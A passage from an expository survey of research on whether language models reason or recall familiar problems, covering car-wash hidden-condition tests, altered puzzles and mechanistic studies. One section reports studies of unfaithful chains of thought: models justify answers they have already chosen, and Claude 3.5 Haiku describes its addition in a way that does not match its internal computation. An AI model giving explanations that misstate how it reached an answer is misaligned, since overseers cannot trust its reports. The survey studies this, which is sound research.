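Recall may also depend on the same components as reasoning. In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch on four-digit sums, 5% of which had a wrong answer, such as 3012 + 2473 = 7143 (the correct sum is 5485). The models first learned to add, and gave correct answers even to the sums with wrong answers in the training data. They memorised the wrong answers only later.

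Du and colleagues applied the model's final output step to its middle layers, a technique called the logit lens, to see what the model would answer if it stopped there. On the sums with memorised errors, the third of four layers still gave the correct first digit about half the time and the memorised one about 10% of the time. In the last layer, the memorised digit had almost completely replaced the correct one.

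A second task suggests that the models used the results of their reasoning even when producing memorised answers. They had to answer questions such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?", which requires working out that the mentor is Drew. Removing the information about Drew from the activations also made the models worse at producing memorised answers, even though a memorised answer shouldn't depend on knowing who the mentor is.

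Something similar could explain why Claude 3.5 Sonnet planned five crossings even after working out that everyone fitted in the boat. But Du and colleagues' models were tiny and had memorised arbitrary errors for exact inputs. An altered puzzle does not exactly match anything memorised, so the comparison is only suggestive.

In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) studied recall in a larger model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Earlier research had found that this model improved on mathematics benchmarks after reinforcement learning even when the rewards were random or were given for wrong answers. Such rewards can't teach mathematics, but they might make the model more likely to use answers it had already memorised.

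Several results support this. On MATH-500, which had probably leaked into the training data, the model became more confident in the correct answers while getting worse at predicting the text of the questions. This pattern did not appear on LiveMathBench, a newer benchmark that had not leaked, or in Llama or OLMo models trained with the same kind of rewards. Patching suggested that retrieval begins in layers 18 to 20 and that later layers adapt to the result. Yan and colleagues could raise or lower scores on leaked questions by strengthening or weakening particular neurons in layers 18 to 20.

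In the patching experiments, a question counted as leaked if the model got it wrong before the training and right afterwards, which may include some questions that improved for other reasons. The experiments also studied recall of a question's own answer, but nobody has shown that the same layers retrieve the answer to a famous problem when the model is given an altered version of it.

### Analogy as a shift between two sets

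Recasting also requires translating between two problems. Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026) built an artificial task to study this step in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Transformers*. The task uses two sets of made-up entities with matching relations, much as planets orbit the Sun and electrons orbit a nucleus. The model learns facts about relations within each set and is given some of the corresponding pairs. It must then find the partner of an entity whose pair it has never seen.

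A one-layer model first memorised the facts, then learned to combine two of them, and learned the analogy last. By then, the numbers representing the two sets had lined up, so that entities with the same role occupied similar places. The model could find a partner by adding the same list of numbers, f, to any entity:

partner ≈ entity + f.

This ability did not appear if there were too few kinds of relation to distinguish the entities' roles, and in some runs the model acquired it and then lost it. Making the model bigger did not reliably help, though the researchers warn that this may be due to the training settings. They found similar signs in pretrained language models, where the two sets lined up over successive layers instead of during training.

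Unlike ordinary problems, Minegishi and colleagues' task includes a special symbol in the prompt indicating that the model should give the partner, so the model, like Gick and Holyoak's participants after the hint, doesn't have to notice that an analogy exists. The task also differs from ordinary problems in that its two sets match perfectly, so the analogy never fails.

### What written reasoning can show

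A chain of thought is much easier to study than activations, but it may not describe how the model reached its answer. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, it replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens, as taught in schools. But they had traced the computation inside the model and found two parallel paths instead. The model learned to explain addition from explanations in its training text, and learned to do addition by a separate process.

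*FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) distinguishes two ways a chain of thought can misrepresent the model's reasoning. In post-hoc reasoning, the model chooses an answer first, then writes steps to justify it. In a spurious chain, the steps look coherent but have no real connection to the question or the answer.

In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) found signs of the first in ordinary factual questions. They asked 15 models 4,834 pairs of questions with opposite answers. In one pair, they asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of a salt flat in Argentina, and whether the salt flat is south of the river. Gemini 2.5 Flash often answered no to both. For the first question it correctly compared the hemispheres, but for the second it argued that "south of" had no real meaning for places so far apart.

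Such contradictions were systematic in 13.5% of the pairs for GPT-4o-mini, but in only 0.37% for DeepSeek R1 and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a short thinking budget. Some may have arisen because the wording affected which facts the model recalled. But probes could partly detect the preference for yes or no before the reasoning began, which makes post-hoc justification more likely.

Arcuschin and colleagues also examined correct answers to problems from the Putnam, a difficult university mathematics competition. One problem is to find every n for which positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ. The answer is n = 1. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without extended thinking, tried one set of numbers for n = 2, which didn't work, and then wrote that "careful examination of the constraints" ruled out every larger n. A real proof could show that for n ≥ 3 all three numbers must be even,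 so halving them gives a smaller solution. The halving could then be repeated forever, which is impossible with positive whole numbers. For n = 2, a similar argument works with division by 3.

In a separate chat, the same model correctly classified the step as invalid. Reasoning models took fewer such steps than their ordinary counterparts, but not zero. Memorised answers can't be the only cause, because the researchers also found these steps in solutions to the 2024 Putnam, which took place after the models' training data ended.

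These results limit what we can learn about a recast from a written solution. If a solution to the infertile-rabbit puzzle contains Fibonacci's growth rule, the famous puzzle clearly influenced the text, but the model may have chosen the answer before writing the rule. The model could also rely on Fibonacci's puzzle without mentioning it. Jang and colleagues' contamination ratio has the same weakness, since it measures only what the model wrote. Arcuschin and colleagues conclude that a chain of thought is more useful for spotting bad reasoning than for certifying good reasoning.

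The written reasoning does reflect some of what happens inside the model, though. Jeong, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought*, used Pólya's stages of problem solving to divide written solutions into eight kinds of step, such as recalling a formula, breaking a problem into parts and translating words into symbols. Probes could distinguish these kinds of step using the activations of three models, most easily in the middle layers.

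For Qwen3-8B, the probes scored 0.94 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.85 for a classifier given only the words. The activations therefore reflect what a step does as well as how it is phrased. GPT-5 assigned the labels, and they are somewhat noisy, since it matched the human majority on 64 of 84 sample steps. None of the eight kinds is "treat this as a known problem", but a similar probe might detect that kind of step.

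### Has anyone traced a recast?

None of these studies has traced the whole process, from the model recognizing a problem as familiar to giving its answer, in a case where the problem doesn't meet a condition the familiar method requires. Lindsey and colleagues came closest, with two examples that each cover part of the process.

Claude 3.5 Haiku reuses its method for addition in texts that contain no explicit sum. The feature that handles numbers ending in 6 and 9 in the sum 36 + 59 is also active when the model has to predict the publication year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal published one volume a year, starting in 1960, so the answer is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for two numbers ending in 9, the prediction changed to 1998. The model was evidently treating the citation as an addition problem. The researchers did not explain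 how it recognised that addition was appropriate, and leave that question for future work.

In the second example, the model recognized a medical condition that the prompt didn't name. The prompt describes a pregnant woman with high blood pressure, abdominal pain and a headache, and asks which other symptom to check for. Features for these findings activated features for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. These led the model to suggest visual disturbances, a known warning sign. When the researchers suppressed the preeclampsia features, the model suggested decreased appetite instead, which fits a gallbladder or bile duct problem.

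The familiar diagnosis was right in this textbook case. Nobody has repeated the experiment with a finding that should rule the diagnosis out, as in Chen and colleagues' trap cases. The method also gave Lindsey and colleagues satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published the successes. Researchers still don't know whether the word "infertile" in the rabbit problem failed to reach the components that chose the growth rule, or reached them and had too little effect.

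## Testing whether an answer depends on the right condition

In February 2026, a Mastodon user asked four chatbots whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away to wash a car. All four said to walk, which would leave the car at home. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, reports that the user's post about this drew 943 comments on Hacker News.

Whether to walk or drive is a familiar question, and for a short trip the familiar answer is to walk. That answer applies only if just the person has to get there, but in the car-wash question the car has to get there too. A solver has to infer this from the goal, whereas the rabbit puzzle stated outright that the rabbits were infertile. The short distance is also a strong cue for walking.

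The question also illustrates a problem of measurement, because a model can answer "drive" without taking the car into account.

### Fifty-three models and 10,000 people

In *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Wunderlich put the question to 53 models for the software company Opper. Each model had to choose "walk" or "drive" and give its reasoning. On the first try, 11 correctly chose "drive". Wunderlich then ran every model ten more times, and only five were right every time: Grok-4, Claude Opus 4.6 and three of Google's Gemini models (3 Pro, 3 Flash and the older 2.0 Flash Lite). Another 15 were right some of the time, and 33 were never right.

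Some correct answers gave reasons that had nothing to do with the car. Perplexity's Sonar first chose "drive" because walking burns calories, and producing the food to replace them supposedly pollutes more than driving 50 metres. In the next ten runs it gave much the same argument but chose "walk" every time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came closer to the right reason in one of its wrong answers, which mentioned that the user might need to drive the car into an automatic wash but still chose "walk".

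The company Rapidata put the same question to 10,000 people, and 71.5% chose "drive". Seven models did better over ten runs, and GPT-5 did about as well, with seven correct answers. The people chose between two buttons and had little reason to think for long, so more of them would probably take the car in real life.

A forced choice makes the answers easy to count, but it rules out replies such as "it depends" or "where is the car?" The question doesn't include the car's location, and walking would be right if the car were already at the car wash. That reading is fairly unlikely, since someone whose car was already there would hardly ask whether to drive. Jo also gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the missing facts, including that the user was at home with a Honda Civic parked in the driveway. Its correct answers rose from 0 to 6 out of 20, so uncertainty about the car's location can explain only some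 of its failures.

### Correct by default

A model that habitually recommends driving would also pass this test. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) suggest in *The Model Says Walk* asking a second question, about going to the same car wash to buy a gift card. The car doesn't need to be there for that, so a model that takes the hidden condition into account will switch to "walk" instead of recommending driving out of habit.

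Li and colleagues therefore test models on pairs of prompts. In the "active" version the hidden condition applies, and in the "removed" version a small edit makes it irrelevant. Let pA be the probability that a model makes the choice that satisfies the condition (here, driving) in the active version, and pR the probability that it makes the same choice in the removed version. Selectivity is the difference:

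S = pA − pR.

A model that always switches has a selectivity of 1. A model that ignores the condition has a selectivity of 0, even if it always drives and so always gets the active version right. There are two kinds of error:

- Under-activation, 1 − pA, means missing the condition when it applies, such as walking to wash the car.
- Over-activation, pR, means acting on the condition when it doesn't apply, such as driving to buy the gift card.

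Wunderlich's test contains only the active version, so it measures pA. A balanced score would average the accuracy on both versions:

B = (pA + (1 − pR)) / 2 = (1 + S) / 2.

Subtracting B from pA gives the bias of the one-sided test:

pA − B = (pA + pR − 1) / 2 = (pR − (1 − pA)) / 2 = (over-activation − under-activation) / 2.

The one-sided score is therefore too high for any model that over-activates more often than it under-activates. The table works this out for two models that Li and colleagues tested and for an imaginary one that always drives:

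| | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Always drives |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided accuracy, pA | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Over-activation, pR | 0.18 | 0.31 | 1.00 |
| Under-activation, 1 − pA | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| Selectivity, S | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.00 |
| Balanced score, B | 0.91 | 0.805 | 0.50 |
| Bias, pA − B | 0.09 | 0.115 | 0.50 |

(With unrounded figures, GPT-5.4's bias is 0.111.)

Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) used the same one-sided design in a much larger benchmark, *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* They gave 12 models 1,145 requests that rest on something impossible, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, identified the problem and refused to go along with it in 54.8% of cases. GLM-5.1 noticed the problem but complied anyway in 44.0% of cases, so recognising a condition does not guarantee acting on it. Because every request is flawed, the scores don't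 show how often the same models would object to a plan that works.

### A hundred matched pairs

Li and colleagues' figures for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 come from CORE-100, a set of 100 pairs whose two versions are almost identical. One pair differs in a single word, which changes a couch that is too heavy to carry into a lamp. The two versions in a pair never differ in length by more than two words.

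The researchers had 22 trained annotators judge the candidates, with five people rating each version. Nobody saw two versions of the same scenario in one round. A pair qualified only if at least four of the five agreed on the best choice in each version, and the best choice changed between them. Of 141 candidates, 100 made it into the set, and the researchers fixed the selection before showing it to any model. Ten models then answered each version seven times, choosing between two options:

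| Solver | pA | pR | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.96 | 0.12 | 0.84 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.83 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.80 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.94 | 0.23 | 0.71 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.65 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.87 | 0.24 | 0.64 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.41 |
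| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.87 |

All ten models over-activated more than they under-activated, so testing only the active versions would have overrated every model and changed their ranking. Claude Opus 4.6 ranks first on the active versions alone but fourth on selectivity. In 19 of the 100 scenarios, it usually chose the option that satisfied the condition in both versions, and there was no scenario in which it usually missed the condition.

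Only DeepSeek V4 Pro was more selective than the human raters. The human score is somewhat too high because the researchers used the same ratings to decide which pairs to keep, and discarded scenarios on which people disagreed.

Over-activation is often the less serious mistake. Someone who drives to buy a gift card wastes a little fuel, while someone who walks to the car wash has to go back for the car. The balanced score treats the two errors as equally bad, so it measures how well a model's choices follow the condition rather than how useful its advice is.

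A model that over-activates can still be recasting the problem, by treating an ordinary question as a trick question. Models in the riddle study made a similar mistake by looking for a trick in riddles that no longer had one. The car-wash question may also have become a familiar problem. Li and colleagues acknowledge that some models may have seen it in training, which would raise their accuracy on active versions. Paired scoring partly corrects for this, because a memorised "drive" is wrong when the car can stay at home.

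### Things that have to be there

The models' remaining under-activation was concentrated in conditions of presence, where some object has to be at the destination. Only 16 of the 100 pairs test this kind of condition. The ten models answered the active versions of these pairs correctly 73% of the time, compared with 92% to nearly 100% for other kinds of condition, such as whether a shop offers a particular service. GPT-5.4 was right 47% of the time and Llama 4 Scout 28%, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were always right. In one scenario, where someone wants new tyres put on a car at a shop across the street, the models said to drive there in an average of only 46% of their answers.

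Li and colleagues found the same weakness in a broader set of 500 prompts, where presence was the hardest kind of condition for 12 of 14 models. In 19 scenarios from this set, they varied the strength of the misleading cue, for example by putting the car wash 50 metres, a ten-minute walk or two miles away. Average accuracy rose from 70% with the strongest cue to 76% and then 84% with the weakest, although the correct answer stayed the same.

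### How distance competes with the hidden condition

Li and colleagues studied this effect more closely in seven open models, varying the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. The models did not write out any reasoning. The researchers simply measured how probable each word was as the final answer and calculated

s = log P(walk) − log P(drive),

which is positive if the model favours walking. They did the same for a trip to a coffee shop, where walking is the sensible choice if the shop is close.

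If the hidden condition determined the answer, s would be negative for the car wash at every distance, and Li and colleagues would expect a flat curve. The condition did shift the whole car-wash curve towards driving, but the curve still fell gradually as the distance grew, in much the same shape as the coffee-shop curve.

Qwen3-32B scored 8.4 for coffee 10 metres away, meaning "walk" was about 4,400 times as probable as "drive". For a car wash at the same distance, it scored 4.9, so "walk" was still about 130 times as probable. The condition had a large effect, but the short distance had a larger one. Among the distances tested, "drive" first became the more probable answer at 2 kilometres for the car wash and at 5 kilometres for the coffee.

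GPT-OSS-120B was the only one of the seven models that favoured driving to the car wash at every distance. It had little preference for walking to begin with, scoring 0.9 for coffee 10 metres away, so a modest shift towards driving was enough to produce the right answer. But in Wunderlich's test, it chose "drive" in only one of ten runs when it also had to give its reasoning. The two tests differ in distance, wording and format, but the contrast is a reason not to judge a model by one question.

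A model could reasonably favour driving more strongly as the distance grows, so a sloping curve is not in itself a fault. The better evidence of a fault is that the other six models' curves began above zero, which means they recommended walking to nearby car washes. Models followed the condition more reliably when it conflicted with some other cues. When Li and colleagues varied the price of a cheaper shop that couldn't provide the service, five of six models chose correctly at every price. The curves may also look different for a model that reasons in writing, which none of the tested models could do.

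### An error in the grading

CORE-100 uses a simple program to read off each choice, but many benchmarks ask a language model to grade free-form answers. Li and colleagues tested how well this works by having GPT-5.4 grade 480 answers whose correctness they already knew. They used one set of instructions that contained only the question, the correct answer and the response, and another that also described the hidden condition from the active version, even when the response was to a removed version.

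With the first set, the grader got all 480 right. With the second, it marked 95 of the 96 correct answers to removed versions as wrong. It was enforcing a condition that no longer applied, the same over-activation the test was supposed to detect in other models. A researcher who used these grades would conclude that the models almost never switched.

### Prompts that seemed to help

One-sided tests can also make a change to the prompt look better than it is. Jo tested six prompts on Claude Sonnet 4.5, with the car wash 100 metres away:

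| Instructions before the question | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 0 of 20 |
| An expert role | 0 of 20 |
| Role and facts about the user | 6 of 20 |
| Role and a reasoning framework | 17 of 20 |
| Role, framework and facts | 19 of 20 |
| Role, framework, facts and further background | 20 of 20 |

The framework, called STAR, comes from advice for job interviews. The model has to describe the situation, task, action and result, in that order. In all 17 correct answers in the fourth row, the model described the task as getting the car to the car wash, while in the three wrong ones it focused on getting the person there. Stating the goal first seems to make the model write down the hidden condition before it chooses. Jo also attributes separate small gains to the facts and the background, but the differences between the last three rows could easily be due to chance.

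The gains did not carry over to a longer prompt. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, tried the same framework on the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6. In a 10-line prompt, the model answered correctly in all 100 trials. In the prompt from Jo's interview-coaching app, which was over 60 lines long, it answered correctly in 0 of 20 trials with one user profile and 6 of 20 with another.

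Jo thinks other instructions in the longer prompt, such as "Lead with specifics", made the model answer before it reasoned. In one response it began with "Short answer: Walk" and then worked out that the user had to drive the car there. This is plausible, but the two prompts differed in many ways. The longer one also told the model to play a job candidate and to keep most answers to 30 to 60 words. Jo also did not test Sonnet 4.6 without the framework, so its perfect score may be partly because it is a better model.

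In both of Jo's studies, the right answer was always "drive", so a prompt that made the model recommend driving regardless of the question would have looked like a complete success.

Li and colleagues avoided this problem by trying three prompts on both versions of their 100 pairs. The prompts told the model to think step by step, to list the conditions necessary for the goal, or to break the goal into steps and resources. Across four models, only one of the 12 comparisons showed an improvement after correction for multiple comparisons. Telling DeepSeek R1 to break down the goal raised its selectivity by 0.04. Half of the 12 estimated changes were negative.

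A fourth prompt had the models imagine that the most salient resource or place was unavailable. DeepSeek R1's accuracy on the active versions hardly changed, but its over-activation rose by 31 percentage points, which lowered its selectivity from 0.84 to 0.53. Testing only the active versions would have missed this harm.

GPT-5.4's average over 100 pairs probably doesn't hide much of a gain on questions like Jo's. Each of the three main prompts raised its accuracy on active versions by only 0.4 points overall. All its errors on those versions came from the 16 presence pairs, so the gain on those pairs would be about 2.5 points. However, the researchers didn't test STAR itself, which might work better than their prompts or suit Claude better than GPT.

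Averaging results across prompts where the hidden condition applies and prompts where it does not can also be misleading. On the 500-prompt set, listing the necessary conditions raised the share of prompts that Llama 4 Scout answered correctly all ten times from 51% to 58%. But the share fell from 67% to 57% on prompts where the hidden condition applied, so the overall gain came from the prompts where it did not.

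### Changing the numbers in a simple question

Removing the decisive condition is only one way to test what an answer depends on. The football-fan rewrites kept a puzzle's logic but changed its setting, Huang and colleagues compared edits that preserve a method with edits that break it, and the contamination ratio measures traces of the original problem in the written reasoning. Another approach is to change a detail that should not affect the answer.

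In *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*, Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026) asked how many sisters Alice's brother has, given how many brothers and sisters Alice has. The answer is one more than the number of Alice's sisters, because Alice is also his sister. For example, a brother has five sisters if Alice has four sisters and one brother, but two if she has one sister and four brothers.

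In the study's earlier edition, *Alice in Wonderland* (2024), GPT-4 almost never solved the first version and almost always solved the second. It had 60 attempts at each, so chance can't explain the difference. The family wasn't too complicated for the models either, since they did well when asked how many girls there were in total, which has the same answer.

The most common wrong answer to the harder version was the number of sisters Alice has. The models may have recast the question as a simpler one about Alice, or forgotten to count her. Adding the redundant sentence "Alice is female" raised the average score, which fits the second explanation better, but scores still differed widely between versions. Among the models tested, all now old, reasoning models such as DeepSeek R1 and o1-mini did clearly better than ordinary ones, though their scores still varied with the numbers in the question.

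Since the same method works for every version, large differences in accuracy mean that something irrelevant is affecting the answers, though the test does not identify what. Steady scores would not prove that a model understood the question. A model that always added one to the number of sisters would get every version right, but would be wrong if asked how many sisters Alice's sister has.

### Repeating close variants

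*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measures how reliable current models are by repeatedly testing them on variations of the same question. It has 544 questions that are easy for people, in 136 groups of four close variants, and 18 models answered every question six times. The strictest score estimates the chance that a model gets 16 answers right in a row, four for each variant in a group.

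If a model answers a question correctly c times out of six, the chance that four of those answers picked at random are all correct is

C(c, 4) / C(6, 4),

where C(n, 4) is the number of ways to choose four things from n. The result is 1 if all six answers are correct, 1/3 if five are and 1/15 if four are. Multiplying the results for the four variants gives the score for the group, so a single wrong answer among 24 cuts it to a third.

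| Model | Correct on a single attempt | All 16 correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 25.6% |

Small differences on a single attempt become large over 16 attempts. Some of the gap for the Claude models comes from refusals, which Kelly and colleagues counted as failures. They also kept only questions that at least one model had failed during development, so the scores probably understate reliability on everyday questions. But 16 of the 18 models came out after the questions were finished, and these models did about equally well on the original questions and the variants.

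Failures were often concentrated in one variant. In a group of four variants about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same one. Of the 108 attempts at that variant, 78 were wrong, compared with 11 wrong attempts across the other three combined. A researcher who tested only one variant from this group could have concluded that nearly all the models had the skill or that hardly any did, depending on which one they chose.

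Repeated trials expose lucky answers such as Sonar's "drive", but they don't necessarily expose a default answer. The variants in a group share the same logic, so a model whose default happens to suit that logic could pass all of them. Li and colleagues' versions with the condition removed are better at detecting such defaults, because the best choice changes.

About 73% of the errors that remained on the exam came from misreading images, such as miscounting objects or misjudging where an arrow pointed, rather than from failed recasts. More reasoning did little to correct these misreadings. Increasing Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high raised its strictest score from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and algorithmic questions, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on visual ones.

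In 8% of the wrong answers, the model either solved the familiar version of a question or accepted a false premise. That is roughly 440 of 58,752 attempts, or under 1%. Most of the exam tests other skills, so this is not the failure rate for altered problems. A language model classified the errors, so the count is approximate, although a second model assigned the same main cause in 84% of cases.

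## Do these failures show that models do not reason?

Failures on altered puzzles, trap diagnoses and car-wash questions have led some researchers to argue that language models do not really reason. Written out in steps, the argument is:

1. Models fail on slightly altered versions of problems that they can solve.
2. Anything that understood the original problem would also solve the altered version.
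3. So models solve the originals by matching patterns, without understanding them.

Even if both premises are true, they apply only to the problems whose altered versions a model failed. To conclude that models in general do not reason, we would need to see such failures across many kinds of problem.

### Who makes the argument

*Line Goes Up?* (Fodor, 2025) comes closest to this version. Fodor cites the finding that new numbers and irrelevant clauses lower models' scores on grade-school maths, and writes that such sensitivity is "not expected of a system which has adequately learned" to solve these problems. Fodor attributes high test scores to statistical associations that generalise poorly, and expected reasoning models to have the same weakness because they learn to imitate the steps of a solution.

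Fodor's best example is BERT, a language model from 2018. Researchers trained it on logic puzzles, and it was nearly perfect on new puzzles generated in the same way. Its accuracy dropped on puzzles generated by a slightly different procedure, almost to chance on the harder ones. The researchers also identified the statistical regularities that BERT had been using, so the evidence for a shortcut went beyond its wrong answers.

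The sceptics interviewed for Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (July 2026) make weaker claims. Melanie Mitchell, who helped design the shuffled-alphabet analogies, accepts that reasoning models are more accurate than ordinary ones. She worries that they may be right for the wrong reasons, which would make them hard to trust. Tal Linzen, of New York University and Google, wants models to apply an algorithm reliably, whether or not anyone calls that reasoning.

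Subbarao Kambhampati, of Arizona State University, thinks models perform "approximate retrieval", which lies between pattern matching and reasoning but is closer to pattern matching. He compares a chain of thought to mumbling to oneself to jog one's memory. In 2025 his group found that replacing a model's correct reasoning text with wrong or irrelevant text did not make it worse at a formal reasoning task. This is good evidence that the text is not a record of how the model gets its answer. But the model might still reason in its activations, so the result doesn't rule out reasoning.

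### How well the failures hold up

Models fail on some altered problems, but several tests exaggerate how often. Huang and colleagues' hard edits also made the problems more difficult, some of Mukhopadhyay and colleagues' puzzles were ambiguous, and Jang and colleagues' answer key contains mistakes.

Fodor finds similar faults in ordinary benchmarks, including a Google dataset about emotions in which one analysis found 30% of the labels to be wrong. Fodor treats these faults as a reason to distrust high scores. By the same standard, there is reason to distrust low scores on altered problems until someone has checked the answers.

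Other failures are harder to dismiss. Claude 3.5 Sonnet found that a group was light enough for the boat, then split it up anyway, and neither difficulty nor ambiguity explains why.

Failure rates have also fallen a lot. Newer models did much better than older ones on the trivialised puzzles, and by 2026 DeepSeek V4 Pro was about as good as human raters at changing its answer when a hidden condition stopped mattering. Individual examples can go out of date within months. When The Decoder covered a sceptical Arizona State University study in *Yet another study doubts that LLM reasoning shows true logic*, its journalist found that GPT-5-Thinking and Gemini 2.5 Pro could already solve the sample task. But Claude Opus 4.6 still got most of the altered riddles wrong in 2026 when it answered without extended reasoning.

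A falling failure rate does not prove that models understand more, because newer models may have seen the altered puzzles in training.

### People miss altered words too

People can understand a problem and still answer an altered version of it incorrectly. In 1981 the psychologists Erickson and Mattson described what is now called the Moses illusion. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many people answer "two", although they know that the ark was Noah's. They miss the change because Moses is close enough to the name they expect. Far fewer make the mistake if the question names someone unrelated, such as Nixon.

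People also reason better about some subjects than others, even when the logic is the same, which psychologists call a content effect. In the best-known example, four cards each have a letter on one side and a number on the other. The visible sides are D, K, 3 and 7, and the task is to choose which cards to turn over to test the rule "if a card has a D on one side, it has a 3 on the other". The answer is D and 7, because a D behind the 7 would break the rule, but most people don't choose the 7. They do much better when the cards show drinks and ages and the rule is that anyone drinking beer must be over 18.

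*Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* (Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2024) tested people and language models on the card task and two other kinds of logic problem. Both tended to do better when everyday knowledge supported the logical answer. Few would conclude that people can't reason because they make mistakes on the card task, show the Einstellung effect, or, as some did, choose to walk to the car wash.

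A more defensible premise is that anyone who understood the original would usually solve an easy altered version, and would correct a slip once someone pointed it out. People who overlook the error in the question about Moses and the ark, for example, readily accept that it was Noah. The evidence on models is mixed. Yan and colleagues told models that the text was correct, which helped only a little, but they did not point to the part that had changed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did recognise an invalid step in its own proof when the researchers asked about it in a separate chat.

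Fodor argues that people make these errors because of lapses of attention and limited working memory, while models make them because they never learned the structure of the problem. That may be true in some cases, but we can't tell from the wrong answers alone. We also need evidence like the regularities that researchers found in BERT's training data.

### Can a test for people measure a model?

The comparison with people assumes that a model's mistakes mean roughly what a person's would. Mancoridis, Weeks and colleagues (2025) challenge that assumption in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*. They point out that a few exam questions can show whether a student understands a concept because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. For example, a student who thinks a haiku's lines have 5, 8 and 5 syllables, instead of 5, 7 and 5, will get every example wrong in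 the same way.

To make this precise, let X be all the pieces of text relevant to a concept, such as possible haikus. An interpretation f gives each piece of text a 1 if it is a valid use of the concept and a 0 if it isn't. Let f* be the correct interpretation and F_h the set of interpretations that people might have. A keystone set S is a minimal set of questions for which

if f is in F_h and f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, then f = f*.

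A person who gets all the questions in S right must understand the concept, but a model might do so and still interpret the concept in a way no person would. Mancoridis and colleagues call this "potemkin understanding", after the fake villages said to have impressed Catherine the Great. Exams for people are therefore valid for models if models can misunderstand a concept only in the ways people do.

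Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. After giving a correct definition, they still failed 40% of the tasks that asked them to produce an example and 40% of those that asked them to edit one. They also misclassified about 28% of examples, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. GPT-4o, for example, correctly explained that any two sides of a triangle must add up to more than the third. Given sides of 7 and 2, it then suggested 4 for the remaining side, although 2 + 4 is less than 7.

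The study did not test people on the same tasks. *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on LessWrong, objects that students also memorise definitions they cannot use, though its author expects people to fail less often than the models did. Mancoridis and colleagues partly addressed this objection by requiring up to four correct classifications as well as a correct definition. Models that met the stricter requirement did only modestly better on further questions.

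A deeper problem is that the definition counts any wrong answer as a misunderstanding. Someone who miscounts the syllables in a line may still know exactly what a haiku is. GPT-4o seems to have made a similar slip when it completed a poem by rhyming "soft" with "out". When asked, it answered that the two words do not rhyme, so it could identify the mistake.

The researchers interpret contradictions like this as incoherence, which they measured by asking models to judge their own examples. On a scale where 0 is perfect consistency and 1 is no better than chance, GPT-4o scored 0.64 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.61. The reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.03 and 0.04. Despite this consistency, R1 was not much better at using concepts, failing 39% of the production tasks and 52% of the editing tasks.

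This reasoning also weakens the sceptical argument. If a model can pass a human exam without understanding the subject, it may also fail an easy question despite having the understanding that the question tests in people. A person who couldn't get everyone across the river in one trip would be very unlikely to solve the nine-crossing version, but o1 did much better on the hard puzzles than on the trivial ones.

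### Unused abilities and useful patterns

A model can also have an ability and fail to use it. The models Zhuang and colleagues tested used arithmetic shortcuts far more often when the prompt encouraged number sense, and models did better on the trivialised puzzles when the setting was changed. A low score on altered problems therefore shows that a model is unreliable, but not that it lacks the ability.

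Lawrence Chan's *Beware general claims about generalizable reasoning* (2025) rejects another assumption behind this conclusion, that pattern matching and reasoning are opposites. People catch balls without solving differential equations, and most mathematicians rely on intuition instead of writing formal proofs. Chan thinks a learner may begin by memorising individual cases, then pick up shallow heuristics and finally deeper ones that work more widely. On this view, the useful question is how widely a model's heuristics work.

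The answer depends on what the patterns consist of. If the word "cycloid" alone makes a model use the standard solution, the pattern is superficial. But if the model responds to the relations that determine which method works, matching the pattern is a large part of solving the problem. The experiments in which models carried methods between topics suggest that some of their patterns are based on these relations.

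### The dispute over The Illusion of Thinking

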